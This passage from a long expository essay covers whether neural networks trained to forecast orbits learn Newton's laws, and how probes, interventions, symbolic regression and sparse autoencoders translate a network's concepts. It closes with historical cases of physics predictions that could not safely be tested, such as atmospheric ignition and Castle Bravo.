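Three of the five formulas leave out the distance r. When the predictions came from the oracle with access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

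Vafa and colleagues write that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. More likely, no short formula describes that function, so the search fit accidental features of each sample. The network still failed to learn an inverse-square law, but the five formulas do not represent five theories of gravity inside it.

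### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result might reflect the change. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning caused the bad result. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to one of its later layers. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's estimate of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear function of the raw positions had a correlation of 0.45, so a good part of the probe's accuracy came from the network's processing.

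They also suggest this happened because the stars in the fine-tuning data all had the same mass, which allowed shortcuts that would not work elsewhere. During fine-tuning, speed and distance became harder to read from the network, while mass did not.

The figure of 0.91 is probably a little too high, since Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its results on the same 50 test sets. The probe's estimates were also off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them contained a 1/r² term plus a remainder that they could not identify. So the original network seems to have held a rough version of the force. Their criticism of fine-tuning is stronger, because they showed that it can also make a network appear to know something it had not learned. In a simulated supernova, which the networks had failed to learn to predict, the probe found almost nothing, yet a fine-tuned network reached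 a correlation of 0.71 because fine-tuning had taught it the answer.

These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because a quantity may be readable from a network without shaping how the network learns something new. An engineer who plans to fine-tune an orbit predictor to calculate forces on a spacecraft should worry about the inductive bias result, even if the original network contained a fair estimate of the force.

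Even a network that has not been fine-tuned can forecast accurately but violate a physical law. Christou and colleagues trained several orbit networks and checked whether the forecast planets kept a constant angular momentum, as real ones do. The network with the smallest position error, averaged over three training runs, produced more drift in angular momentum than a network with three times the squared error.

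### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and three Stanford colleagues looked for the cause of the original failure, starting with the bins. The network stores a separate list of initially random numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from training that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only partly. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these numbers had an R² of about 0.86. When the Stanford team used these estimates to plot a circular orbit, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

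They argue that the poor map made gravity impossible to learn, since a network that can't work out distances can't work out gravity. This seems too strong. The network's forecasts were accurate, so it still had the positions, but they were not laid out along a straight line, much as if some awkward g had been applied to them. More plausibly, this layout made the force hard to learn.

In a toy version with simple waves in place of orbits, the team measured how the map improves with D, the number of training tokens, and worsens with V, the number of bins:

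1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. In larger runs, adding data helped less.

The team then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, so the network no longer had to learn the map. This made the forecasts drift until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the team added random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. Finally, they varied the context, the number of past positions the network could use.

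They tested these changes on a simpler world with a single planet and a star that always has the same mass. The context turned out to decide which variables a linear probe could read best:

| Context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's size and direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

It makes sense that a network with two positions would need the force. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions relative to the star, Δt is the time between them, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant, then for short steps the next position is approximately

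r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ − GM(Δt)² r₁/|r₁|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit one ellipse to all of them and follow it.

The networks with long contexts also made smaller forecasting errors. The formula doubles any error in r₁, while a fit to many points averages out errors. Anyone choosing between these networks by forecasting accuracy would have picked the ones that fit ellipses over the ones that compute forces.

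The probes show what can be read from a network, but the team did no interventions to test whether the network uses it. Each network also contained an imprecise version of the other's variables, since an R² of 0.9 is not negligible. The team tested forecasts only for new orbits around the same star, drawn from the same range of sizes and shapes as the training data.

They also speculate that a network with Newton's forces could handle situations radically unlike its training, and that a curve-fitter could not. The experiments did not test this, since they included no heavier star or second planet. The formula above suggests that the network with forces would fail with a heavier star. It sees only two positions at a time, and it takes a third to show how sharply the path bends and therefore reveal GM. The network would thus have no way to detect that the star differed from the only one in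 its training. The network with 100 positions would at least have the evidence, though it was not trained to use it to detect a different star.

Liu argues more modestly, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that many world models may do equally well when a network has only one task, and that adding tasks where the others fail would favour Newton's. For example, a model based on ellipses works for planets but fails for chaotic motion, such as that of three stars of similar mass.

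### Three ways to differ from Newton

"The network has not learned Newton's laws" could describe three quite different situations:

- The network has patchwork rules, which work on familiar cases and fail unpredictably elsewhere.
- It has a correct account of a limited domain in other variables. Kepler's ellipses are right for one planet and one star.
- It has a full reformulation, which agrees with Newton on every case but uses other variables.

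*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two versions of a machine that predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws smooth curves through past records of Mars's position. The other works out where the Earth and Mars are on their orbits and derives the direction from that. Both can fit the same records, but only the second can help predict where Mars would appear from Venus.

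Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton each fully reformulated Newton's mechanics, and their versions are equivalent for ordinary problems. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks that could express either version. On textbook problems, the networks learned a complete account of one kind or the other. On less standard problems, only Lagrange's version continued to work. So two accounts that look like reformulations of each other on one range of problems may not be equivalent on a wider one.

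We cannot tell from unfamiliar variables alone whether a model has learned Newton's physics or only Kepler's account. Ellipses can represent all of Newton's physics if the rule f lets their size and direction change as other planets pull on the orbiting planet, and astronomers have calculated orbits this way since the eighteenth century. If f keeps every ellipse fixed, the same variables give only Kepler's account.

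The training objective doesn't determine which inner model a network learns, either. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) built a task where a network could obtain the same quantity from single observations or from how they changed over time. The network kept using single observations even when Vakalis reversed which method mattered more for accuracy. Near the point where using changes over time became workable, training runs with the same data and design gave different results.

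### Adding a Jupiter

A second massive planet should expose both patchwork rules and fixed ellipses, at least in principle. Take an Earth-like planet 1 AU from a Sun-like star, and add a body with Jupiter's mass, about 1/1,047 of the Sun's, at Jupiter's distance of 5.2 AU. At their closest, the two planets are 4.2 AU apart. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so

Jupiter's pull ÷ Sun's pull ≈ (1/1,047) × (1/4.2)² ≈ 0.00005

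or about 5 parts in 100,000. How long does it take for this to move the Earth by one of the network's bins?

A rough first estimate treats Jupiter's pull as a constant push on a free body. The Sun accelerates the Earth by 4π², or about 39.5, AU per year per year, and Jupiter accelerates it by about 0.0021 in the same units. Setting ½ × 0.0021 × t² equal to 0.014 AU gives t ≈ 3.6 years.

The true wait is much longer. Jupiter pulls on the Sun too, by about 3.5 parts in 100,000 on the same scale, so the Sun and the Earth largely move together. The Earth also overtakes Jupiter every 13 months, and most of the pushes forwards and backwards along its orbit cancel. What builds up is a slight error in the length of the year. Suppose that both orbits are circular, and that the forecaster matches an ellipse to the Earth's position and velocity at the start. To first order, the Earth then drifts away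 from the forecast by at most about

2π × 3.5 × (1/1,047) × (1/5.2)³ ≈ 0.00015 AU per year

where 3.5 is the worst case over all the places where the planets could start. At that rate, the Earth needs about 95 years to drift by one bin. A weekly sequence of 1,000 positions covers less than 20. A smaller drift would tip an occasional position into the next bin, but so would the network's ordinary errors. Its typical error grew about 44-fold between one step ahead and 100 steps ahead, so even forecasts at six-month intervals would probably miss the effect.

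To tell the accounts apart, a tester has to choose more revealing additions:

| Added body | Patchwork rules | Fixed ellipses | Newton's law, in any variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too light to matter | Earth's forecast may change | No change | No change |
| Jupiter, at 5.2 AU | May change | No change | Less than one bin for about a century |
| Ten times Jupiter's mass, at 2 AU | May change | No change, and soon wrong | More than one bin, usually within a year or two |

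The network receives positions but not masses, so the heavy body's mass is evident only from its effect on the Earth's motion. The tester would have to supply a stretch of motion in which the heavy body is already pulling on the Earth, then check whether the network correctly predicts the motion that follows.

Vafa and colleagues left the pulls between planets out of their simulation because those pulls are so small. The simulated planets therefore follow fixed ellipses exactly, and a network that had learned the ellipses perfectly would fit all its data but fail the test with the heavy body. Including the pulls might not have helped much. Vakalis found that a network trained only to predict the next token did not learn a statistic that would have improved its loss by about 0.3%, although the same kind of network learned it when trained to report it. Learning the pulls between planets would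 improve the loss even less, because their effect stays smaller than one bin for decades.

Christou and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first row of the table. They trained networks on one-planet systems, then added another body that exerted no pull on the planet. A real planet's motion would not change, but the networks' forecasts got worse.

Networks sometimes pass tests of this kind. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video models to predict how an object hanging from a ceiling moves in an earthquake. One of them, Wan, also predicted the motion accurately for shaking, objects and scenes that were not in its training data. This is evidence that Wan learned something better than a patchwork, but again the evidence comes entirely from the model's behaviour.

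### Can better evidence break the tie?

Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for the general problem that evidence can fit more than one theory. In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and conditions. When the prediction fails, we can't tell by logic alone whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong.

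In the experiment by Christou and colleagues, the network failed when they added a second planet because it could not handle the two together, in a format it had never seen. When they ran it on each planet separately, its forecasts for the original planet were as good as before, so the failure did not show that the network lacked a sound account of an orbit.

W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. He later suggested that rival theories might fit all possible observations. If that is right, the problem with g affects all of science.

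Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied in 1991 that a tie between theories is usually temporary, because the instruments that determine what we can observe and the background theories used to make predictions both change. If the network read positions to the nearest millionth of an AU, about 150 kilometres, Jupiter's effect on the Earth would show within about a month instead of a century. Astronomers can also use background theories to work out Jupiter's mass from the motion of its moons, and then calculate how far Jupiter should move the Earth before they look.

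They also argued that evidence can support a theory without being one of its predictions about the matter in dispute. In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls. His result supports Newton's account of the planets, because the same law covers both, but it doesn't support an account that describes only elliptical orbits.

This is a good answer when two theories differ about something, as fixed ellipses and Newton's law do. Even then, it may not break the tie, because someone has to build the instrument or think of the case, and patchwork rules may fail where nobody thinks to look. New instruments cannot help when one theory is a full reformulation of the other. If one version predicts a new kind of reading from its state, the other can apply g⁻¹ to its own state and predict the same reading. It is then reasonable to call them one theory in two notations, since they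 don't disagree about the world. But anyone who wants to read a planet's velocity from the unfamiliar version still has to find g.

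## How a network's concepts are translated, and how a translation is tested

Researchers can find g one part at a time. They usually start with a single human variable, such as a planet's distance from its star, and look for it in the network's activations.

### One variable at a time

Let z be the list of activations at one layer of a network that forecasts orbits, and let r be the planet's distance from the star. Translating r takes five steps:

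1. Run the network on several thousand simulated orbits, and record z and the true r at each moment.
2. Fit a linear probe, r̂ = w·z + b, choosing the weights w and the constant b to bring r̂ as close as possible to r. Check it on other orbits.
3. Write down what should follow if the network uses this reading as the distance. A larger r should weaken the star's pull, so the forecast path should bend less.
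4. Intervene. The smallest change that makes the probe read r_new is z′ = z + (r_new − r̂) w/|w|². Put z′ in place of z and let the network finish its forecast.
5. Compare the new forecast with the written prediction. Repeat with random changes of the same size, which should not have the same effect.

A good fit shows only that someone could calculate r from the activations. The intervention tests whether the network does anything with it.

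A toy network has two activations, z₁ and z₂, which both always equal r, but its output depends only on z₁. Three probes, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), all read r perfectly. If an experimenter uses (0, 1) to raise r by one, only z₂ changes and the output stays the same, so that probe reads information that the network does not use. Using (1, 0) changes the output as it should. So does using (½, ½), because the intervention then raises both activations by one, although half of this probe's reading comes from z₂, which the network does not use. Interventions can rule out some of the maps that fit equally well, but they often leave more than one.

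In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this on a network that predicts legal moves in Othello. The network had seen lists of moves but never a board. A probe with one hidden layer identified the contents of the squares with an error rate below 2%, while a linear probe got about a fifth of them wrong. The researchers then altered the network's activations until the first probe's output showed a board with one square changed, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. The predictions had about 0.1 errors per board, compared with 2.7 without the intervention. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

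The linear probes had failed because the human variable was poorly chosen. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes read the same network almost perfectly when each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. The network predicts moves for both colours, and the rules are the same for both in these terms. "Mine" and "yours" are familiar concepts, but it still took people some time to think of using them.

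The same approach works on models of physics. Rio Fear and colleagues (2025) took a large network trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They averaged its activations over runs with a chosen feature, such as vortices, and subtracted the average over runs without it. Adding this difference to the activations in a new run made the feature appear, and subtracting it removed the feature.

### Why these trials are cheap

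A translation is a hypothesis, and researchers test it much as Galle tested Le Verrier's, by making a prediction and checking it. Because the predictions are about the network, each test takes seconds, a wrong guess harms nobody, and anyone with a copy of the network can repeat the test. Supporting a claim that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Researchers can run a small network that many times in hours, while collecting that many trials from named Atlantic storms would take about 230,000 years at the 2025 rate of 13 a year.

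Unlike an astronomer studying Mars, an experimenter can also restore the network to exactly the same state, change one number, and see what difference it makes.

All of this evidence is about the network, so it can show that a translation is correct even when the network's model of the world is false. Suppose a network had learned Ptolemy's astronomy, in which planets move on circles upon circles. A probe might read the size of one of Venus's circles from the network, and changing that value might change the forecast just as Ptolemy's geometry implies. The translation would be correct, even though no such circle exists.

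A translation can't replace testing a model against the world, but it can make the testing more efficient, because a reader who knows what the model assumes can work out which observation would show it to be wrong. In Ptolemy's system, Venus never gets to the far side of the Sun, so it can never look almost fully lit. In 1610, Galileo saw it nearly full. Someone with only a list of forecast positions would have had no reason to check Venus's phases.

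### Good scores for the wrong reason

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang used a control task to show why probes need to be simple. They trained probes to read parts of speech from a language model's activations, then trained the same kinds of probe on labels they assigned to words at random. A linear probe scored about 97% on the real task and 71% on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer also scored about 97% on the real task but 93% on the random one, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about what the language model represents.

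A network can also encode information that its task doesn't require. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained language models on a task where the right answer did not depend on certain properties of the sentences, such as tense. Probes could still detect those properties with accuracy well above chance.

A mistranslation is harder to notice when two quantities always go together in the data. In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) placed scanned objects in reconstructions of real scenes and ran a simulator that recorded the forces at each point. They then trained small decoders to estimate those forces from the activations of ten vision models, which they left unchanged. Gravity was 9.81 m/s² in every training video, but they varied it between 0.98 and 20 m/s² in a further set.

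The decoders still got the direction of gravity right, but their error in its strength rose for all ten models. For the best model, it rose from about 14 to 34 on the benchmark's scale. The decoders had been trained only on Earth's gravity, so they had no reason to learn to read any other value. That could explain the larger errors, which Cavada and colleagues take as a sign that the models depend heavily on Earth's gravity. Eight of the ten models ended up with errors between 33 and 36, although they had started between 14 and 22. This is roughly what one would expect if every decoder kept giving 9.81 m/s². The vision models might still represent how fast things fall quite well. Checking this would require training the decoders on varied gravity and testing them on values left out of the training.

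Another of their checks changes the input instead of the activations. They asked 31 video models questions about objects, such as an object's mass, with the object visible and then with it hidden. Twelve scored higher with the object hidden. These models seem to have often guessed the answer without using the image of the object, which is possible for a question such as the mass of a board game.

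### When nobody knows what to look for

Each of these methods starts from a variable that somebody has thought of. *From Kepler to Newton* acknowledges that its own probes have this limit and suggests adding a component that would search a network's activations for simple relationships and write them out as laws.

Symbolic regression already does part of this translation, and it works best when the network's designers have decided which part of the network should contain the formula. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of real positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). Each body had one adjustable number. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a component of the network took their separation and their two numbers and produced a vector. The network added up the vectors acting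 on a body and divided the sum by the body's number to get its acceleration.

Dividing the vector by this number applies Newton's second law, so the number had to act as a mass and the vector as a force. The researchers also built in his third law by making the two bodies in each pair exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They fixed the Sun's number at 1 because doubling every mass and every force would leave all the accelerations unchanged.

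After training, they took 500 examples of what went into the force component and what came out. A search program tried more than a hundred million formulas made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and scored them by how much accuracy they gained for their extra complexity. The winner was Newton's law:

force ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The masses were less accurate, with an average error of 9.1%. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect anything else in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. When the researchers replaced the force component with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%.

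The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose forecasts drifted away from the real orbits after several months. A perfectly faithful translation would have reproduced the network's mistakes, but the search selected for simple formulas and so left them out. This helps a physicist, but the omission may matter to someone who needs to know what the network itself will do, because the network will go on making those mistakes.

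Lemos and colleagues say they could not have found the law without their built-in assumptions. The general-purpose network in the orbit experiments had none of these assumptions, and the same kind of search on its outputs gave five unrelated formulas. Still, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes how an earlier version of the method, applied to a simulation of dark matter, produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures.

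### A network with a narrow middle

Researchers can count a model's variables without naming any of them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, using videos of moving objects, including a double pendulum, which is a pendulum with a second one hanging from its end. Physicists describe its state with four numbers (an angle and a speed of rotation for each arm), while a single frame of the video contains 49,152.

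The researchers trained a network to predict the next two frames from the last two through a layer much smaller than the frames but much larger than the four variables needed to describe a double pendulum. They then treated each recorded set of activations in that layer as a point and looked at how the points were spread out. If the points lie on a surface with d dimensions, the number within a small distance ρ of any given point grows in proportion to ρ^d. Doubling the distance takes in about four times as many points on a flat sheet and about eight times as many in a solid block. This method correctly gave four dimensions for the double pendulum and six when one of the arms could stretch. The researchers rounded the estimates to the nearest even number because positions and speeds come in pairs, so the method relied on some knowledge of mechanics.

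Finally, a second network compressed the activations into four numbers, then reconstructed the activations from them. Forecasts that used the larger layer soon became blurry, while those that passed through the four numbers stayed stable for longer.

Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer network to convert the four numbers into the usual variables, the angles and speeds of the arms. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and about 90 and 130 degrees per second for the speeds. The four numbers therefore contain this information, at least roughly, but extracting it with a five-layer network is far more complicated than reading one number as the angle of the upper arm. Chen and colleagues left the translation into human physics to future work.

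As the algebra in the last section implies, nothing in the training favours textbook variables over an invertible scrambling of them. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that variables trained without further constraints often jump abruptly while the object moves smoothly. Requiring the variables to change smoothly made them far better behaved. This requirement rules out many scramblings, but smooth variables need not be familiar.

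### Splitting activations into features

Large networks have far too many variables to squeeze through four numbers, and a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations z as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of which are zero at any moment:

f = ReLU(Wz + b), and z ≈ Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses W, b, D and c to minimise

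|z − (Df + c)|² + λ × Σfᵢ

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing z, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises active features. Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find. They look at the inputs where a feature is active, guess what it stands for, and test the guess by changing the feature.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at a time. One was active on text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model's answers described the model as the bridge. Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette (2025) used the method on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and found features including ones for tropical cyclones, sea ice and the cycle of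 day and night. Changing the cyclone feature altered the forecast hurricanes in physically sensible ways.

These features are not a complete or unique description of the model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. In Anthropic's experiment, the features left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

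Minimising the average error may also be the wrong goal. A feature that is active once in ten million inputs barely affects that average, so the autoencoder may not learn it, however much it matters when it appears. People who already know what they want to detect may not need a sparse autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that ordinary linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests, including requests unlike those in the training data.

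### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a concept that has no name. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In a 2025 PNAS paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for concepts that strong human players might not have.

The researchers took positions where AlphaZero had considered a good line of play and a worse one, and searched for directions in its activations that scored higher along the good line. They then filtered these candidate concepts. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if that version improved on other positions of the same kind. To test whether it was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns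 from human games could.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions chosen for these concepts. Next they studied such positions along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without being given verbal definitions of the concepts. Finally they tried new positions, and all four did better than they had at the start.

Four players is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. But the result suggests that people can learn to use a variable that is now alien to them. It is weaker evidence about AlphaZero's chess as a whole, because the filter discarded most of the candidates. Many of those may have been meaningless directions, and some may have been concepts that nobody could have learned from a handful of examples.

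### Is there a short translation?

Whether translation will keep working as AI systems improve depends partly on how similar their concepts will be to ours. Alignment researcher John Wentworth, who wrote *Natural Latents* with David Lorell, proposes the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on them.

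Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, gives a gas in a box as the standard example. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. Before long, the only initial information that still helps an observer predict the gas is the number of molecules, their total energy and the size of the box. This follows from how gases behave, so it applies to any observer, whether human, machine or alien. But Wentworth calls the question of how a network internally represents such summary quantities "wide open".

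In contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, identifies this difference as the main source of their disagreement about AI risk, and gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

Yudkowsky's reply to that post was more moderate. He would not be surprised to find electrons among an AI's concepts. He expects bigger differences in concepts related to action, and the biggest in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, people class some things as easy to understand, but a machine with no sense of effort might not have that category. He thinks human values are largely of this kind. Wentworth later accepted that an AI would not use such concepts the way people do, but thought it might still need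 them to predict people.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* instead predicts that an advanced AI's concepts of dogs and tables will stay close to ours, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. It argues that alien concepts are very likely in theoretical physics and mathematics, because people keep replacing their own concepts there. For example, our idea of matter is completely different from the ancient Greeks', though our idea of a dog is much the same. The argument seems persuasive about physics, but Yudkowsky's electrons could still survive as a useful approximation in a stranger theory.

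A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that any system with much smaller prediction errors than ours must use a different ontology, even if it understands people perfectly well. Its human concepts would then be part of its model of people, and it would forecast everything else in other terms. A probe could easily find the human concepts and give a misleading impression of how the system works. An intervention might reveal whether a concept is used only to model people. If changing the concept altered the system's forecasts of what people will say but not of what will happen, it would belong to the model of people.

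Wentworth also considers an extreme case, an AI that models everything as quantum fields. It could predict people, since its fields would include them, but it would have no variable for a person. A translation would have to define one in terms of the fields, and that definition might exist but be too long to be usable. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky actually expects faithful translations to be possible but very long.

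Length matters because it affects how much testing a translation needs. Suppose that it takes k yes-or-no choices to specify one, so that there are 2^k candidates. A wrong candidate that errs in a share ε of cases will pass n independent trials with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance that at least one such candidate passes is therefore no more than 2^k × (1 − ε)^n. To keep this below 5%, an experimenter needs about

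n ≈ (0.69k + 3) ÷ ε

With a single translation fixed in advance, k is zero and this is the 3/n rule again. For an error rate of 1%, the numbers are:

| Choices needed to specify the translation | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 100 | about 7,200 |
| 1,000,000 | about 69 million |

This bound is conservative, and good fitting methods often need far fewer trials. But each trial requires a case where somebody already knows the right human description. A computer can generate as many of these cases as needed for simulated planets, but getting a person to judge 69 million cases would be impractical for most purposes.

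Today's language models are weak evidence in the dispute, because they learned from text that people wrote and would probably share many human concepts whether or not those concepts are natural. GraphCast, which learned from weather records, and AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, are better evidence. Both contain variables that people can recognise or learn, which favours Wentworth. But researchers report the features they managed to interpret, and a network could have many of those while using uninterpreted features for much of its computation.

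## Physical predictions that could not safely or quickly be tested

Physicists have had to act on predictions that nobody could test beforehand, either because a failure might have killed everyone or because the event had no precedent. By contrast, Galle risked only a night's work when he looked for Neptune, and someone who mistranslates a network's activations loses a few seconds.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

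At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned that a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat and might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945 without that measurement.

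The air did not ignite, but this was weak evidence that the next bomb would be safe. After one trial without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%, and later bombs would be much more powerful.

In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case for safety in a classified Los Alamos report. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy:

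safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

The burning can spread only if this ratio falls below one. For the gains, they used

energy gained per nucleus per second = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre of air, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and σ is the cross section, the target area one nucleus presents to another. The brackets mean an average over all speeds in the hot gas. The last number is the most energy one fusion could release, in millions of electronvolts, and the ½ is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

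Energy is lost mainly through electrons. Hot nuclei collide with electrons and heat them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

Where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They set σ to the maximum that the size of the nuclei allows, as if every pair that touched would fuse, and assumed that all the energy released would stay where it was produced. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and the report's abstract, quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes this as "disquieting". Just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, the safety factor was only about 1.6. By the formula above, each nucleus would then gain about 1.3 MeV every microsecond and lose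 about 2.1.

The safety factor of 1.6 applies at about 116 billion degrees. Bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, so the small margin is not alarming. According to the report, electrons in a fireball big enough to matter would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would increase the margin.

The report could not rule out some more complicated way of burning, and it called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nuclei about the size of nitrogen. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who made the measurements, was not told their purpose. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

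Nobody could safely test whether the atmosphere would burn, but Zucker could measure the most uncertain number in the argument that it wouldn't. The calculation had shown which number to measure and in which direction an error would be dangerous.

### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of two

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, Los Alamos scientists detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual explosion was 15 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

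The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction of lithium-7. The bomb's fuel contained both lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons split lithium-6 to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, but a fast neutron can split it into tritium and helium and release another neutron, which can make more tritium. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) repeats this account as an example of a model that was too narrow.

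Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the explanation is false. When Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. The explanation was believable because physicists at Los Alamos raised their estimate of the lithium-7 reaction's cross section more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault, perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be known.

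The designers chose every variable in their calculation and knew what each meant, yet their answer was wrong by a factor of two. Physicists then accepted a wrong explanation of the error for about seventy years. Understanding a model's variables doesn't guarantee that the model is right, but it did make the explanation checkable, because anyone who blames lithium-7 can be asked how much energy it supplied.

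*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the official history, reports that before the test, the scientists in charge of safety asked the designers for the largest possible yield as well as the most likely one. The designers' answer allowed for 15 megatons. The task force used maximum yields to decide how to protect people and most likely yields to decide how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, assumed an even higher maximum when he set the distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

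This precaution did not protect people from the fallout. The forecasters thought the winds were too slow to carry it to the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik. It reached both of them and Utirik, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because the height and shape of the cloud depend only weakly on it. A 7-megaton test the following month produced a cloud of similar size. So the error about where the fallout would go put the islanders in danger, and the separate error in the yield made the contamination worse.

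### Experiments that nature has already run

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, critics worried that its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore examined what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate.

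They began with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. When a cosmic-ray proton of energy E strikes a proton at rest, the energy available to make new particles is approximately

available energy ≈ √(2 × E × mc²)

where mc², the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, is about 0.94 billion electronvolts. The collider was designed to reach 14 trillion electronvolts. Solving for E gives about 10^17 electronvolts, and astronomers have detected cosmic rays with a thousand times that energy, which would make about 30 times as much energy available as the collider does.

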